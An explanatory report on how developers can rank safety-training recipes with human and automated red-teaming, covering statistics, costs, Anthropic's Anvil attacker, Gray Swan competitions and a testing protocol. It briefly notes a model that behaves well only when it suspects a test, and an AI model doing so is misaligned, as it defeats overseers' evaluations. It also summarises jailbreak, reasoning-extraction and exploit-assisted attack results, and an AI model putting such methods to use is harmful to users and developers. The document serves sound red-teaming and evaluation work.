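These differences are sometimes small compared with the gap between methods. The two methods in *DACE* were 12.83 points apart, so seed variation could hardly have reversed their order. But two or three runs give only a rough estimate of that variation. With three, the true standard deviation could plausibly be from half to six times the observed one. Many of the models also failed far more often than the finalists do, so the figures do not apply directly to success rates near 1%.

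Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) ran the largest experiment of this kind in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They took small models pretrained on 25 different datasets, with three pretraining runs per dataset, and gave each the same safety training twice with different seeds. They then tested all 150 models on the same prewritten attacks. The dataset accounted for 49% of the variance in how often the models failed to refuse, the pretraining run for 32%, and the safety-training seed for 19%. When they ranked two datasets using one model from each, the order disagreed with the order given by the averages of all six models per dataset 23.4% of the time.

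Finalists normally start from the same pretrained model, so the 19% is the most relevant part. In this experiment, it corresponds to a standard deviation of roughly 2 percentage points, on an average non-refusal rate of 53%. The seed had little effect on which attacks worked. Across prompts, the success rates of two models from the same pretraining run had a correlation of 0.984. But the most effective of the 91 attack templates was the same for both models in only 67% of cases.

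The variance of a recipe's observed success rate therefore has three main parts. If k people each attack all R training runs of a recipe, and hold n conversations in total, it is approximately

(variance between runs)/R + (variance between people)/k + (variance between attempts)/n

The last part includes randomness in the model's answers. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that, on average, repeated answers to the same prompt switched between refusing and complying 7.8% of the time at the least random setting and 19.4% at a much more random one.

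Suppose D's true rate varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. With one run, a team of 20 and an intra-class correlation of 0.05, the three parts are as follows:

| Source of variation | Variance (squared percentage points) | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Training run | 0.04 | More runs |
| Red-teamers | 0.25 | More people, or having the same people attack every recipe |
| Attempts | 0.09 | More conversations |

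Variation between training runs is the smallest source of error here, but more red-teaming doesn't reduce it. Even if the developer measured the exact success rate of one run of C and one run of D, C's run would be the safer one 24% of the time. With four runs of each recipe, C's average success rate would be lower only 8% of the time. The developer could divide the same 1,000 conversations among the four runs, so most of the extra cost would be for training.

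Whether this variation counts as an error depends on what the developer will release. If it releases the same model that the red-teamers attacked, an unusually safe run of C is a good choice. If it plans to train again, perhaps with newer data or on a larger model, it needs the recipe that is safest on average, because the luck of one run will not carry over. In that case, the fresh test of the winning recipe should use a new training run as well as new conversations, since the original run may have won partly through a lucky seed.

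## Can automated attacks add to or replace the human comparison?

Testing four training runs of each finalist means attacking 16 models, and 20 people would soon run out of time. A program can attack each model thousands of times without fatigue. If its memory is cleared before every session, nothing from its attacks on A carries over to D. The developer can also repeat the test next month with exactly the same attacker, whereas people will have learned something in the meantime.

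However, thousands of runs of one program are like thousands of conversations by one person, in that they don't show how often anyone else would succeed. Suppose that 0.4% of human conversations break C with methods the program also uses, and another 0.8% break it with methods only people think of. For D, the figures are 0.7% and 0.3%. People then break C 1.2% of the time and D 1.0%, as in the running example. If the program does as well as people with the shared methods, it breaks C 0.4% of the time and D 0.7%. C then looks safer than D, though people break it more often, and more runs would make this wrong ranking look more certain.

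### Twenty-three wins and a tie

In an October 2026 update to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic announced that an automated system had outperformed the participants in its bug bounties, which pay outsiders to find weaknesses. The bounties ran between April 20 and September 11 and tested the classifiers that block help with biological weapons. The system attacked the same three generations of classifiers with the same eight questions. It beat the best human submission on 23 of the 24 pairs of classifier and question, and tied on the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks to months.

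The system's lead over people is unlikely to be luck. The 24 results are not independent, because each question appears three times, but the system did better on all eight questions. If the system and people were equally good, one or the other would win all eight less than 1% of the time.

智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026) is a Chinese news report on a longer account that the company published in November. The system, Anvil, runs many independent sessions of Claude. The comparison measured how severe a jailbreak each side found. Anvil's jailbreaks were also more severe on average when both sides made the same number of requests, so its advantage did not come only from making more of them.

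Some of Anvil's wins may have been easy, because even a partial success would beat people on questions where they found little or nothing. In one bounty, people spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks and found a high-severity jailbreak for only one of the eight questions, plus weaker ones for three others. Anvil may also have had better access. The company's previous automated system could not probe the classifiers' scores, which suggests that Anvil can, and the bounty participants may not have been able to.

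In a separate test, Anvil tried to make protected models reveal their hidden reasoning. It got its first substantial leak after 435 requests, while human experts needed about 102,200, or 235 times as many. That ratio is very uncertain because it is based on only one first leak from each side. If each side had a constant chance of success per request, the 95% interval for the ratio would run from about 6 to 9,000. Better evidence of Anvil's strength is that it had succeeded on at least 38 of 76 tasks after as many requests as the experts needed for their first leak.

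The success criterion can matter as much as the attacker. In cybersecurity, Anvil broke all 24 combinations of task and model. Outside experts tried 22 of them and reported breaking 11, but in nine of those they used a second model with weaker or no safeguards to write or run attack code. The company counts an attack only if the protected model does all the work, so only two of the experts' successes count, although real attackers would not restrict themselves this way.

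These results are strong evidence that a program can now find serious failures faster than people, at least on this company's safeguards. But they don't show that Anvil and people would agree on which classifier generation is safest. Breaking all 24 combinations in the cybersecurity test doesn't rank the models either.

### What people still find

Researchers at the company also compared how the two sides had attacked the biological-weapons classifiers. They took samples of the attacks, and Claude sorted them into 54 strategies:

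| Who used the strategy | Number of strategies |
|---|---|
| Both people and Anvil | 30 |
| Only people | 18 |
| Only Anvil | 6 |

A developer that relied on Anvil alone would therefore have missed a third of the strategies. Those were mostly weaker, with a median score of 0.38, compared with 0.65 for the strategies only Anvil used. Anvil had the higher average score on 21 of the 30 shared strategies. Because these were samples, a strategy found on only one side may be rare on the other rather than absent.

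Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) note in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* that people often miss unnatural but highly effective inputs that programs find. But people have also discovered methods that work on many models and do not emerge naturally from automated attacks.

Automated attackers also differ from each other. With a similar budget, Anvil completed 118 of 124 cybersecurity tasks and its predecessor completed 75. According to 智东西, Anvil usually succeeds more often when it runs on a stronger Claude model. The developer should therefore use one fixed version of the attacker for all four finalists. A 2025 study found that average success rates for people and programs are hard to compare because human participants put in such uneven effort.

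### When the model is more capable than its attacker

Panfilov and colleagues studied how attack success depends on the abilities of the attacker and the target. They took 22 open-weight models, removed their safety training so they wouldn't refuse to attack, and gave them four attack methods that imitate human red-teamers. The 29 targets included closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In each of more than 600 pairings, the attacker had up to 25 tries at each of 50 harmful requests. The researchers kept the result of the attacker's best method.

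Panfilov and colleagues measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. An attacker's average success rate rose almost in a straight line with its score. The highest success rate any attacker achieved against a target declined gradually as the target's score approached that of the strongest attacker, then fell quickly once the target's score was higher. They conclude that people, whose capability they treat as fixed at a score of 89.8%, will succeed less and less as models improve.

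That forecast is plausible, but no people took part in the experiment. MMLU-Pro is a crude measure of red-teaming skill, and people can improve theirs by practicing, cooperating and using AI tools. More capable models may also have had better safety training, and the effects of the two are hard to separate. Four early Llama models were much harder to break than expected from their scores. According to the study, this suggests that heavy safety training can protect a model against stronger attackers.

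Finalists trained from the same starting model should be about equally capable, so the capability gap between attacker and target cannot explain why one finalist is safer than another. The gap mainly affects how many attacks succeed. The study fits an S-shaped curve, on which very weak attackers almost always fail and very strong ones nearly always succeed, so differences between recipes are easiest to see in the middle. In the running example, A's odds of breaking are about twice D's. Suppose that ratio stayed the same against a stronger attacker, which is not certain. An attacker that broke D 41% of the time would then break A 59% of the time, and separating the two would take about 130 attacks per recipe instead of 2,300.

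### Attacks from public competitions

People can also invent attacks and have programs repeat them. Gray Swan has run 19 public competitions since September 2024 and paid more than $1 million in prizes. It uses attacks from the competitions in its tracker's tests, which it runs on each new model release. By early December 2026, it had published reports on 78 models. It keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data.

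Replaying a collection of human-written attacks makes it easy to compare a new model with older ones, and the collection includes ideas that an automated attacker might not have had. However, it has the usual biases of replayed attacks, so it needs regular additions.

The newest competition ran from November 16 to 27, 2026. Gray Swan counts each message as an attempt, and the success rate ranged from 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. The 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages and broke models 157,308 times, but only 1,179 of them, about a quarter, broke any model. Participants sent an average of nearly 1,300 messages each in 12 days, so some may well have used programs to send them.

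### Do people and programs agree on the order?

The best evidence for replacing people would be that live attacks by people and by programs ranked a set of similar recipes in the same order. The closest published results don't make this comparison. Timm and colleagues, for example, found a rank correlation of 0.93 between two sets of prewritten attacks on two poorly protected models.

Anvil's developers checked whether a faster automated test would preserve a ranking. They built a library of 79 sessions, each pairing a task with a strategy that had worked before. With the library, an evaluation took three hours instead of about a day, and the versions of the classifier that blocks leaks of hidden reasoning stayed in the same order. This is useful for fast testing, but the check compared one automated test with another, not with human red-teaming.

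The same project compared three measures of progress over a series of updates to that classifier:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded attacks that got through | 31.5% | 0.4% |
| Requests Anvil needed before half its sessions succeeded, Opus 5.5 | 2,631 | 9,003 |
| Requests Anvil needed before half its sessions succeeded, Fable 5.1 | 1,254 | 3,764 |
| Success rate of extraction attempts in real traffic, Opus 5 | 18.6% | 8.1% |
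| Success rate of extraction attempts in real traffic, Fable 5.1 | 33.8% | 0% |

All the measures improved, including the one based on real users. The company warns that other protections changed during the same period, so the classifier may not account for all of the improvement. Judging by the recorded attacks alone, the problem would have looked almost solved, but Anvil, which adapts, needed only about three times as many requests as before to succeed. The table doesn't show whether Anvil and real attackers would rank the models in the same order, because the Anvil figures are for Opus 5.5 and the traffic figures are for Opus 5.

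A developer could run both human and automated attacks on its own finalists, but one campaign would reveal little about whether the two methods rank recipes the same way. Four recipes can be ranked in 24 orders, so two unrelated rankings match exactly about 4% of the time. Human testers also make ranking errors. With 1,000 conversations per recipe, they rank C and D correctly only about two-thirds of the time, so even a perfect automated test would often disagree with them. The developer would have to compare the two rankings over many releases.

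### How cheap scores can sharpen a human study

Automated results can be useful even if they are not good enough to choose the winner. Suppose the developer has a long list of goals, and people have time to try only a random sample of them on C and D. A program tries every goal on the list many times. If the program's gap between C and D averages 3 percentage points on the sampled goals but only 2 points on the whole list, then people happened to get goals on which C looks unusually bad. The human result probably exaggerates the gap too, so the developer can subtract part of the excess:

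adjusted gap = human gap − β × (automated gap on sampled goals − automated gap on all goals)

If the human gap is 0.8 points and β is 0.5, the adjusted gap is 0.8 − 0.5 × (3 − 2) = 0.3 points. Statisticians call the automated score a control variate. The best value of β is the correlation ρ between the human and automated gaps, multiplied by the standard deviation of the human gaps and divided by that of the automated ones. (Here ρ is not the intra-class correlation, for which the same letter is common.) With that β, and enough automated runs to know the average for the whole list, the variance of the result is multiplied by 1 − ρ²:

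| Correlation ρ | Variance that remains | Human sample that matches 1,000 without the adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 91% | 910 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 750 |
| 0.7 | 51% | 510 |
| 0.9 | 19% | 190 |

A correlation of 0.7 therefore cuts the necessary human sample roughly in half. The adjustment does not favor either recipe, because the excess averages zero across random samples of goals. If the program predicts human results poorly, the developer wastes some computing time but does not get a biased answer. The answer could be biased if the developer instead picked the winner from the program's results.

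Prediction-powered inference, a newer method from machine learning, applies the same idea in a different order. It starts with the automated result for the whole list and corrects it by the average difference between human and automated results on the sample. In its simplest form, this is the formula above with β = 1. If the human and automated gaps have equal variance, the remaining variance is 2(1 − ρ) times that of the human data alone, or 60% at a correlation of 0.7. Below a correlation of 0.5, the method makes the estimate less precise than using only the human data. More flexible versions avoid this by estimating β from the data.

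Neither method can remove luck from rare events. Suppose success rates on D vary between goals as much as they varied between red-teamers in the earlier example, with an intra-class correlation of 0.05. Even if a program measured the true rate for every goal exactly, its rates would have a correlation of only √0.05, or 0.22, with the outcomes of single human conversations, and adjusting for them would reduce the variance by 5%. The correlation would reach 0.7 only if people held about 18 conversations per goal and the developer compared the program's rates with the average outcome for each goal. If people try every goal on the list equally often, the adjustment is zero because the sample is the whole list.

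### The correlation has to hold among the finalists

A test that predicts human results well across all models may predict them poorly among finalists, because the finalists differ less. In Gray Swan's November competition, the weakest model broke 38 times as often as the strongest. Among the finalists, A breaks only twice as often as D, a range about a fifth as wide on a logarithmic scale. Suppose an automated test had a correlation of 0.95 with human success rates across the competition's models. If its errors were just as large for the finalists, the correlation among them would be about 0.5. The test would then explain about 25% of the variance in human success rates, down from 90%, so most of its apparent benefit would disappear.

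The correlation can vanish if the developer tuned the recipes against the automated test. The finalists may all have perfect scores on that test, and any small differences may reflect luck or fixes that work only against the automated attacker.

A test can still be useful after methods have been tuned on it. Chen and colleagues found that their agents' best methods, tuned on public safety tests, also improved results on a held-out test, in longer automated conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But these measures were all automated, and they compared the tuned models with the original model. An improvement over the original is easier to detect than a difference between two good recipes.

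The safest course is to adjust using scores from one automated attacker that was not used to train or screen any of the recipes. The developer also needs to measure the correlation on the finalists, preferably adding data from earlier campaigns. With human results for only 20 goals, an observed correlation of 0.5 has a 95% interval from about 0.07 to 0.77, so the adjustment could reduce the human sample needed by almost nothing or by more than half.

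## What can a realistic budget tell apart?

Even if automated scores halve the number of human attacks a comparison needs, the developer still has to pay experts for the rest. Published campaigns show roughly how many expert hours companies have been able to buy. With some assumptions about the experts' speed and skill, we can work out the smallest difference between recipes that a developer could detect in those hours.

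### What real campaigns have cost

| Campaign | People | Hours | Attempts or requests | Prizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Constitutional Classifiers test (2025) | about 183 active | about 4,720 | – | $95,000 paid in total |
| Its successor, final version only (2026) | – | about 1,736 | 198,000 | up to $35,000 each |
| GPT-5, all campaigns (2025) | over 400 | over 5,000 | – | – |
| Gray Swan's competition on AI agents (2026) | 464 | – | 271,588 | $40,000 in total |
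| Claude Fable 5 bug bounty (2026) | – | about 1,000 | about 100,000 | – |
| Claude Fable 5.1, one outside company (2026) | – | about 74 | over 6,500 | – |

The first row is the best documented. Sharma and colleagues estimated hours from usage logs, calibrating the estimate against the hours that 69 participants reported. To check it, they repeatedly fitted the length of their activity intervals on 45 participants and predicted the total for the other 24. The usual bootstrap interval was much too narrow, so they widened it until it contained the reported total 90% of the time. The resulting interval for the whole program was 3,242 to 7,417 hours. The $95,000 therefore comes to about $20 an hour, with a range of $13 to $29.

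Cunningham and colleagues used five-minute activity intervals for the successor. OpenAI divided the GPT-5 total, which looks larger, among many campaigns on subjects including violent attacks, jailbreaks, hidden instructions and biological weapons. The average tester contributed about 12.5 hours.

The newest figures are for single models. SC Media reports that the Fable 5 bounty produced two task-specific jailbreaks and no universal ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes 74 hours of attacks on the next version by the company Trajectory Labs. Prizes have also grown. Dziemian and colleagues describe a $40,000 prize for the earlier competition, and Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports $300,000 for the new one.

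Automated attacks can be expensive too. OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip in an automated search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. At an assumed $1.50 an hour, that would cost about $1 million.

In the running example, 4,000 conversations at an assumed 15 minutes each take 1,000 hours. In the three campaigns that report both requests and hours, people sent 88 to 114 requests an hour, so 15 minutes is enough for about 20 to 30 messages. Prize money is a poor estimate of what these hours cost, because prizes reward only success and a comparison requires steady effort on every recipe. If an hour costs $150, including recruitment and judging, the campaign costs $150,000.

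### The smallest gap each budget can detect

At four conversations an hour, a red-teamer can have one conversation with each of four recipes per hour of work. The table below shows how high the worse recipe's true attack success rate must be for a two-sided test at the 5% level to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

| Better recipe's true rate | Who attacks | 1,000 hours | 5,000 hours | 20,000 hours |
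|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Separate teams | 18.0% | 13.3% | 11.6% |
| 10% | Same people | 15.0% | 12.1% | 11.0% |
| 1% | Separate teams | 4.9% | 2.3% | 1.6% |
| 1% | Same people | 3.4% | 1.8% | 1.4% |
| 0.1% | Separate teams | 1.24% | 0.42% | 0.23% |
| 0.1% | Same people | 1.15% | 0.39% | 0.21% |

These figures assume that each person holds 50 conversations with every recipe they attack. The intra-class correlation is 0.05 in the first four rows and 0.005 in the last two, where the lower value keeps the relative differences in skill the same as at 1%. When the same people attack every recipe, their true success rates on any two recipes correlate at 0.8. The figures also assume perfect judges, one training run per recipe and no correction for multiple comparisons. They use a normal approximation, which makes the 1,000-hour column slightly too optimistic.

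With 1,000 hours and the same people on every recipe, the developer can reliably detect a recipe that fails more than three times as often as D, but not A, which fails twice as often. Separating A from D takes about 3,600 hours. A large developer could manage that, but it equals most of the effort that went into all of GPT-5's campaigns. Separating C from D takes about 62,000 hours, or 31 person-years of full-time work, which is far more than any published campaign has used.

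When failures are common, the same budget is enough to detect much smaller relative differences. With 5,000 hours, a difference is detectable if the worse recipe's failure rate is about a fifth higher than a better recipe's rate of 10%, but it must be almost four times as high if the better recipe's rate is 0.1%. Pairing also helps less in the last two rows, where nearly all the uncertainty comes from luck.

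### Finding enough experts

In the table, a larger budget means more people. If the same people attack every recipe, the three budgets require 20, 100 and 400 red-teamers, each working 50 hours. Separate teams would require four times as many, each working 12.5 hours. If the developer instead kept its original 20 people and had them work five times as long, the smallest rate it could distinguish from D's 1% with 5,000 hours would be 2.6%, compared with 1.8% for 100 people.

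Recruiting even 100 red-teamers is difficult. The first Constitutional Classifiers test received 800 applications and invited 405 people, but only about 183 became active, even though that took only 15 queries, at least three of them blocked. At that rate, 100 active red-teamers require about 440 applications, and 400 require about 1,750. Specialists are scarcer. OpenAI's campaign on violent attacks had 25 experts, and one of its biology campaigns had 19.

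People can work in parallel, so the calendar time depends mainly on how many hours each person works. At five hours of concentrated attack a day, 50 hours per person takes two working weeks. Recruitment, training and judging add to that, and the recipes have to stay unchanged in the meantime. Twenty people would need ten weeks to complete 5,000 hours, and by then the developer may have a better recipe to test.

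Some breaks also take longer than any of these schedules allow. Cunningham and colleagues collected jailbreaks that answered all eight questions on the last-generation classifier, and the red-teamers reported taking an average of 27 hours to find each one. The only such jailbreak on the exchange classifier took 100 hours. In the running example, each person spends 12.5 hours on each recipe, so a campaign against targets this strong would usually end before anyone found such a jailbreak. The developer could give a few people much more time, but it would then learn more about what determined attackers can do than about which recipe is safest.

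### What a wrong choice costs

A developer that cannot tell C from D will often choose C, but that choice has a regret of only 0.2 percentage points. More testing is therefore useful because it lowers regret, not because it raises statistical power.

The next table uses the same assumptions for the four finalists. The same people attack all four, and the developer picks the recipe with the fewest successful attacks.

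| Testing | Chance of choosing D | Average regret | Cost of this step | Failures avoided by this step, per million hostile conversations | Cost per failure avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random choice) | 25% | 0.43 points | – | – | – |
| 1,000 hours | 54% | 0.15 points | $150,000 | 2,700 | $55 |
| 5,000 hours | 77% | 0.05 points | $600,000 | 1,030 | $580 |
| 20,000 hours | 94% | 0.01 points | $2,250,000 | 400 | $5,600 |

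If the model will face a million hostile conversations and the average failure does $500 of harm, the first 1,000 hours of red-teaming are well worth their cost, but the next 4,000 are not quite. With ten million hostile conversations, each failure avoided would cost a tenth as much, and the developer should buy the additional 4,000 hours too.

Before a campaign, the developer doesn't know the true rates, so it has to average this calculation over plausible rates. More testing has little value if the recipes are nearly equal, because choosing the worse one makes little difference. It also has little value if one recipe is already far ahead, because new results are unlikely to change the choice. Testing is most useful when the recipes may differ a lot and it is still unclear which is better.

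The campaign would count ordinary failures, and the recipe with the fewest of them might not be the one least likely to cause a disaster. This matters even if the risk of a disaster seems to justify a longer campaign. If one failure in a million led to a disaster costing $10 billion, that would add $10,000 to the expected cost of every failure, and even the last 15,000 hours would seem to pay for themselves. But at 5,000 hours the campaign would record about 285 successful attacks, almost certainly none of them disastrous. The developer should test the catastrophic goals separately, with the strongest attackers it can find.

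More hours of the same red-teaming also can't reveal a failure that the test conditions hide, such as a model behaving well only when it suspects a test. If that is the main worry, the money is better spent on a different kind of test.

### Other uses for the same hours

Ranking is the best use of the human stage if the finalists may differ by a factor of two or more and are otherwise equally good. In that case, even 1,000 hours of red-teaming more than doubles the chance of choosing the safest recipe. But if the finalists are probably close, the developer could use the experts in other ways.

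A developer could simply reject any recipe with a gross flaw. Suppose 20 people each hold five conversations with every recipe, which takes 100 hours in all, and the developer rejects any recipe that the group breaks at least five times. A recipe with a true break rate of 15% would fail this test more than 99% of the time, and one with a rate of 1% would fail about 1% of the time. Gross flaws can be cheap to find. The prewritten attacks in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* broke two leading models for under $300 each.

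The flaw may lie outside the recipe, though. In the first Constitutional Classifiers test, one report looked like a universal jailbreak until Sharma and colleagues found a software error that let people keep receiving text for a while after a classifier had flagged it. Such an error could lead a developer to reject one recipe for a fault that all four might share.

Finding and repairing failures can improve safety more than choosing a better recipe can. If repairs halved D's success rate, they would prevent 5,000 failures per million hostile conversations, about five times as many as increasing the time spent on ranking from 1,000 to 5,000 hours would prevent. In one GPT-5 campaign, two outside groups tested ChatGPT's connections to other services for two weeks and reported 47 findings. OpenAI identified ten notable problems among them and changed its safeguards before release.

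Finding failures also makes better use of results that are too sparse for a ranking. Trajectory Labs never obtained a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone, so a count of such exploits would be zero. But it reported 11 candidate breaks, and in four of those sessions it obtained an exploit with the help of a second, less capable model. Anthropic judged that its policy allows most of what Fable 5.1 contributed. These results are useful for deciding whether the policy is right, though they are almost no help in ranking Fable 5.1 against another model.

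But every repair creates a new model, which the earlier counts no longer describe. Repairs may also block only the attacks that people reported. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI reproduces each reported jailbreak, fixes it and tests again, but retesting with the same jailbreak cannot show whether a slightly different one would work.

### Is a more useful recipe safe enough?

Safety is rarely the only difference between finalists. The system in the first Constitutional Classifiers test would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, which made it impractical as a product however well it resisted attack. Oathout and colleagues also count refusing a legitimate request as a failure.

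Suppose C refuses fewer legitimate requests than D, so the developer would prefer C as long as it is not much less safe. The developer can check this with a non-inferiority test, which medical researchers use to show that a cheaper or gentler treatment is not appreciably worse than the standard one. The developer sets a margin in advance, which is the largest increase in attack success rate it would accept. It adopts C if the whole 95% confidence interval for C's rate minus D's lies below that margin.

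For example, 80 people each hold 50 conversations with C and 50 with D, which takes 2,000 hours. They break C 48 times in 4,000 conversations and D 40 times, a gap of 0.2 percentage points. With the skill differences assumed above, the standard error of the gap is 0.28 points. The upper end of the interval is

0.2 + 1.96 × 0.28 = 0.75 points

C passes with a margin of 1 point but fails with a margin of 0.5 points. If the true gap is 0.2 points, it would take about 13,800 hours to have an 80% chance of passing with the 0.5-point margin.

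D's failure rate is only 1%, so with a margin of 1 point the developer would be accepting a recipe that might fail twice as often. It should set the margin from the number of extra failures it would tolerate in use, and only then check whether its budget covers the test. If it chose the margin to suit the budget, the test could pass a recipe that fails more often than the developer would tolerate.

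Weak red-teaming is also more dangerous here than in a ranking. If the attackers are careless or unskilled, they will rarely break either recipe, so the gap will be close to zero and C will pass easily. The developer therefore needs a positive control here too, and should compare each new release with a fixed standard. If each release may instead be 0.5 points worse than the one before, four releases could get worse by 2 points in total without failing a test.

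The Fable 5.1 system card contains the data for a test like this, although it uses single requests, which are easier to resist than a human attacker. With the instructions used on Claude's website, Fable 5.1 refused 0.34% of benign requests and Fable 5 refused 0.59%. Fable 5.1 gave harmful answers to 0.47% of harmful requests and Fable 5 to 0.46%. If the published margins of error are 95% intervals, Fable 5.1's rate of harmful answers is at most about 0.12 points higher, so it would pass a test with a margin of 0.2 points. Without those instructions, the rates of harmful answers were 5.33% for Fable 5.1 and 3.06% for Fable 5, so Fable 5.1 would fail. The developer should therefore test the configuration it plans to release.

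Human red-teaming seldom provides enough data for such a clear answer. Anthropic's production classifier needs about a fortieth as much computing power as the exchange classifier, so it would be attractive even if it were only as robust. But red-teamers found just one serious vulnerability in the production classifier and two in the exchange classifier. With counts this small, the upper end of the 95% interval has the production classifier up to 11 times as vulnerable as the exchange classifier.

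### A protocol for the four finalists

A developer with about 1,000 hours can combine most of these uses. The plan below gives 800 hours to the comparison and 200 to a fresh test of the winner.

1. Write the whole plan before the first attack, including the goals, the definition of a success, the analysis and the rule for ties. Oathout and colleagues recommend agreeing on what counts as a violation before testing starts. Keep the goals and rewards the same until the comparison ends.

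2. Choose 40 goals, and have every red-teamer try each goal once on each recipe. Goals can differ greatly in difficulty: in the first Constitutional Classifiers test, one question yielded to only four reports and another to more than 30.

3. Recruit 20 experts for 40 hours each, plus a two-hour warm-up on an older model with known weaknesses. The warm-up adds 40 hours to the budget. The older model also serves as the positive control.

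4. Randomly assign five people to each of the four counterbalanced orders. Hide the recipes behind labels that differ from person to person, and don't let the red-teamers share discoveries until the comparison is over. Pay them by the hour, with the same bonus for a success on any recipe.

5. Have two people judge every conversation without knowing the recipe, and a third settle disagreements. Sharma and colleagues found that many of their highest-scoring reports had exploited the automatic grading and contained little that was truly dangerous.

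6. Pause after five conversations per person with each recipe. Reject any recipe with five or more successes, unless the cause is a fault in the test system. Start the remaining 35 goals in a newly counterbalanced order.

7. Calculate one success rate per person for each recipe, and base the confidence intervals on the differences between those rates.

8. Treat recipes within five successes of the lowest count as tied. At this budget, five successes are about one standard error of the gap between C and D. Among tied recipes, choose the one that refuses the fewest legitimate requests, if automated tests show a clear difference. Otherwise choose the one with the lowest count, which is still the most likely to be safest. B will often tie with D under this rule, so a developer that cares less about unnecessary refusals should set a smaller margin.

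9. Repair the serious weaknesses in the winner, then give it to 20 new people for 40 conversations each. If the repaired model's true rate is 1%, they will break it about eight times in 800 conversations, and the 95% interval will run from roughly 0.3% to 3%. Decide in advance what upper limit would stop the release. If the recipe will be trained again before release, test the new model.
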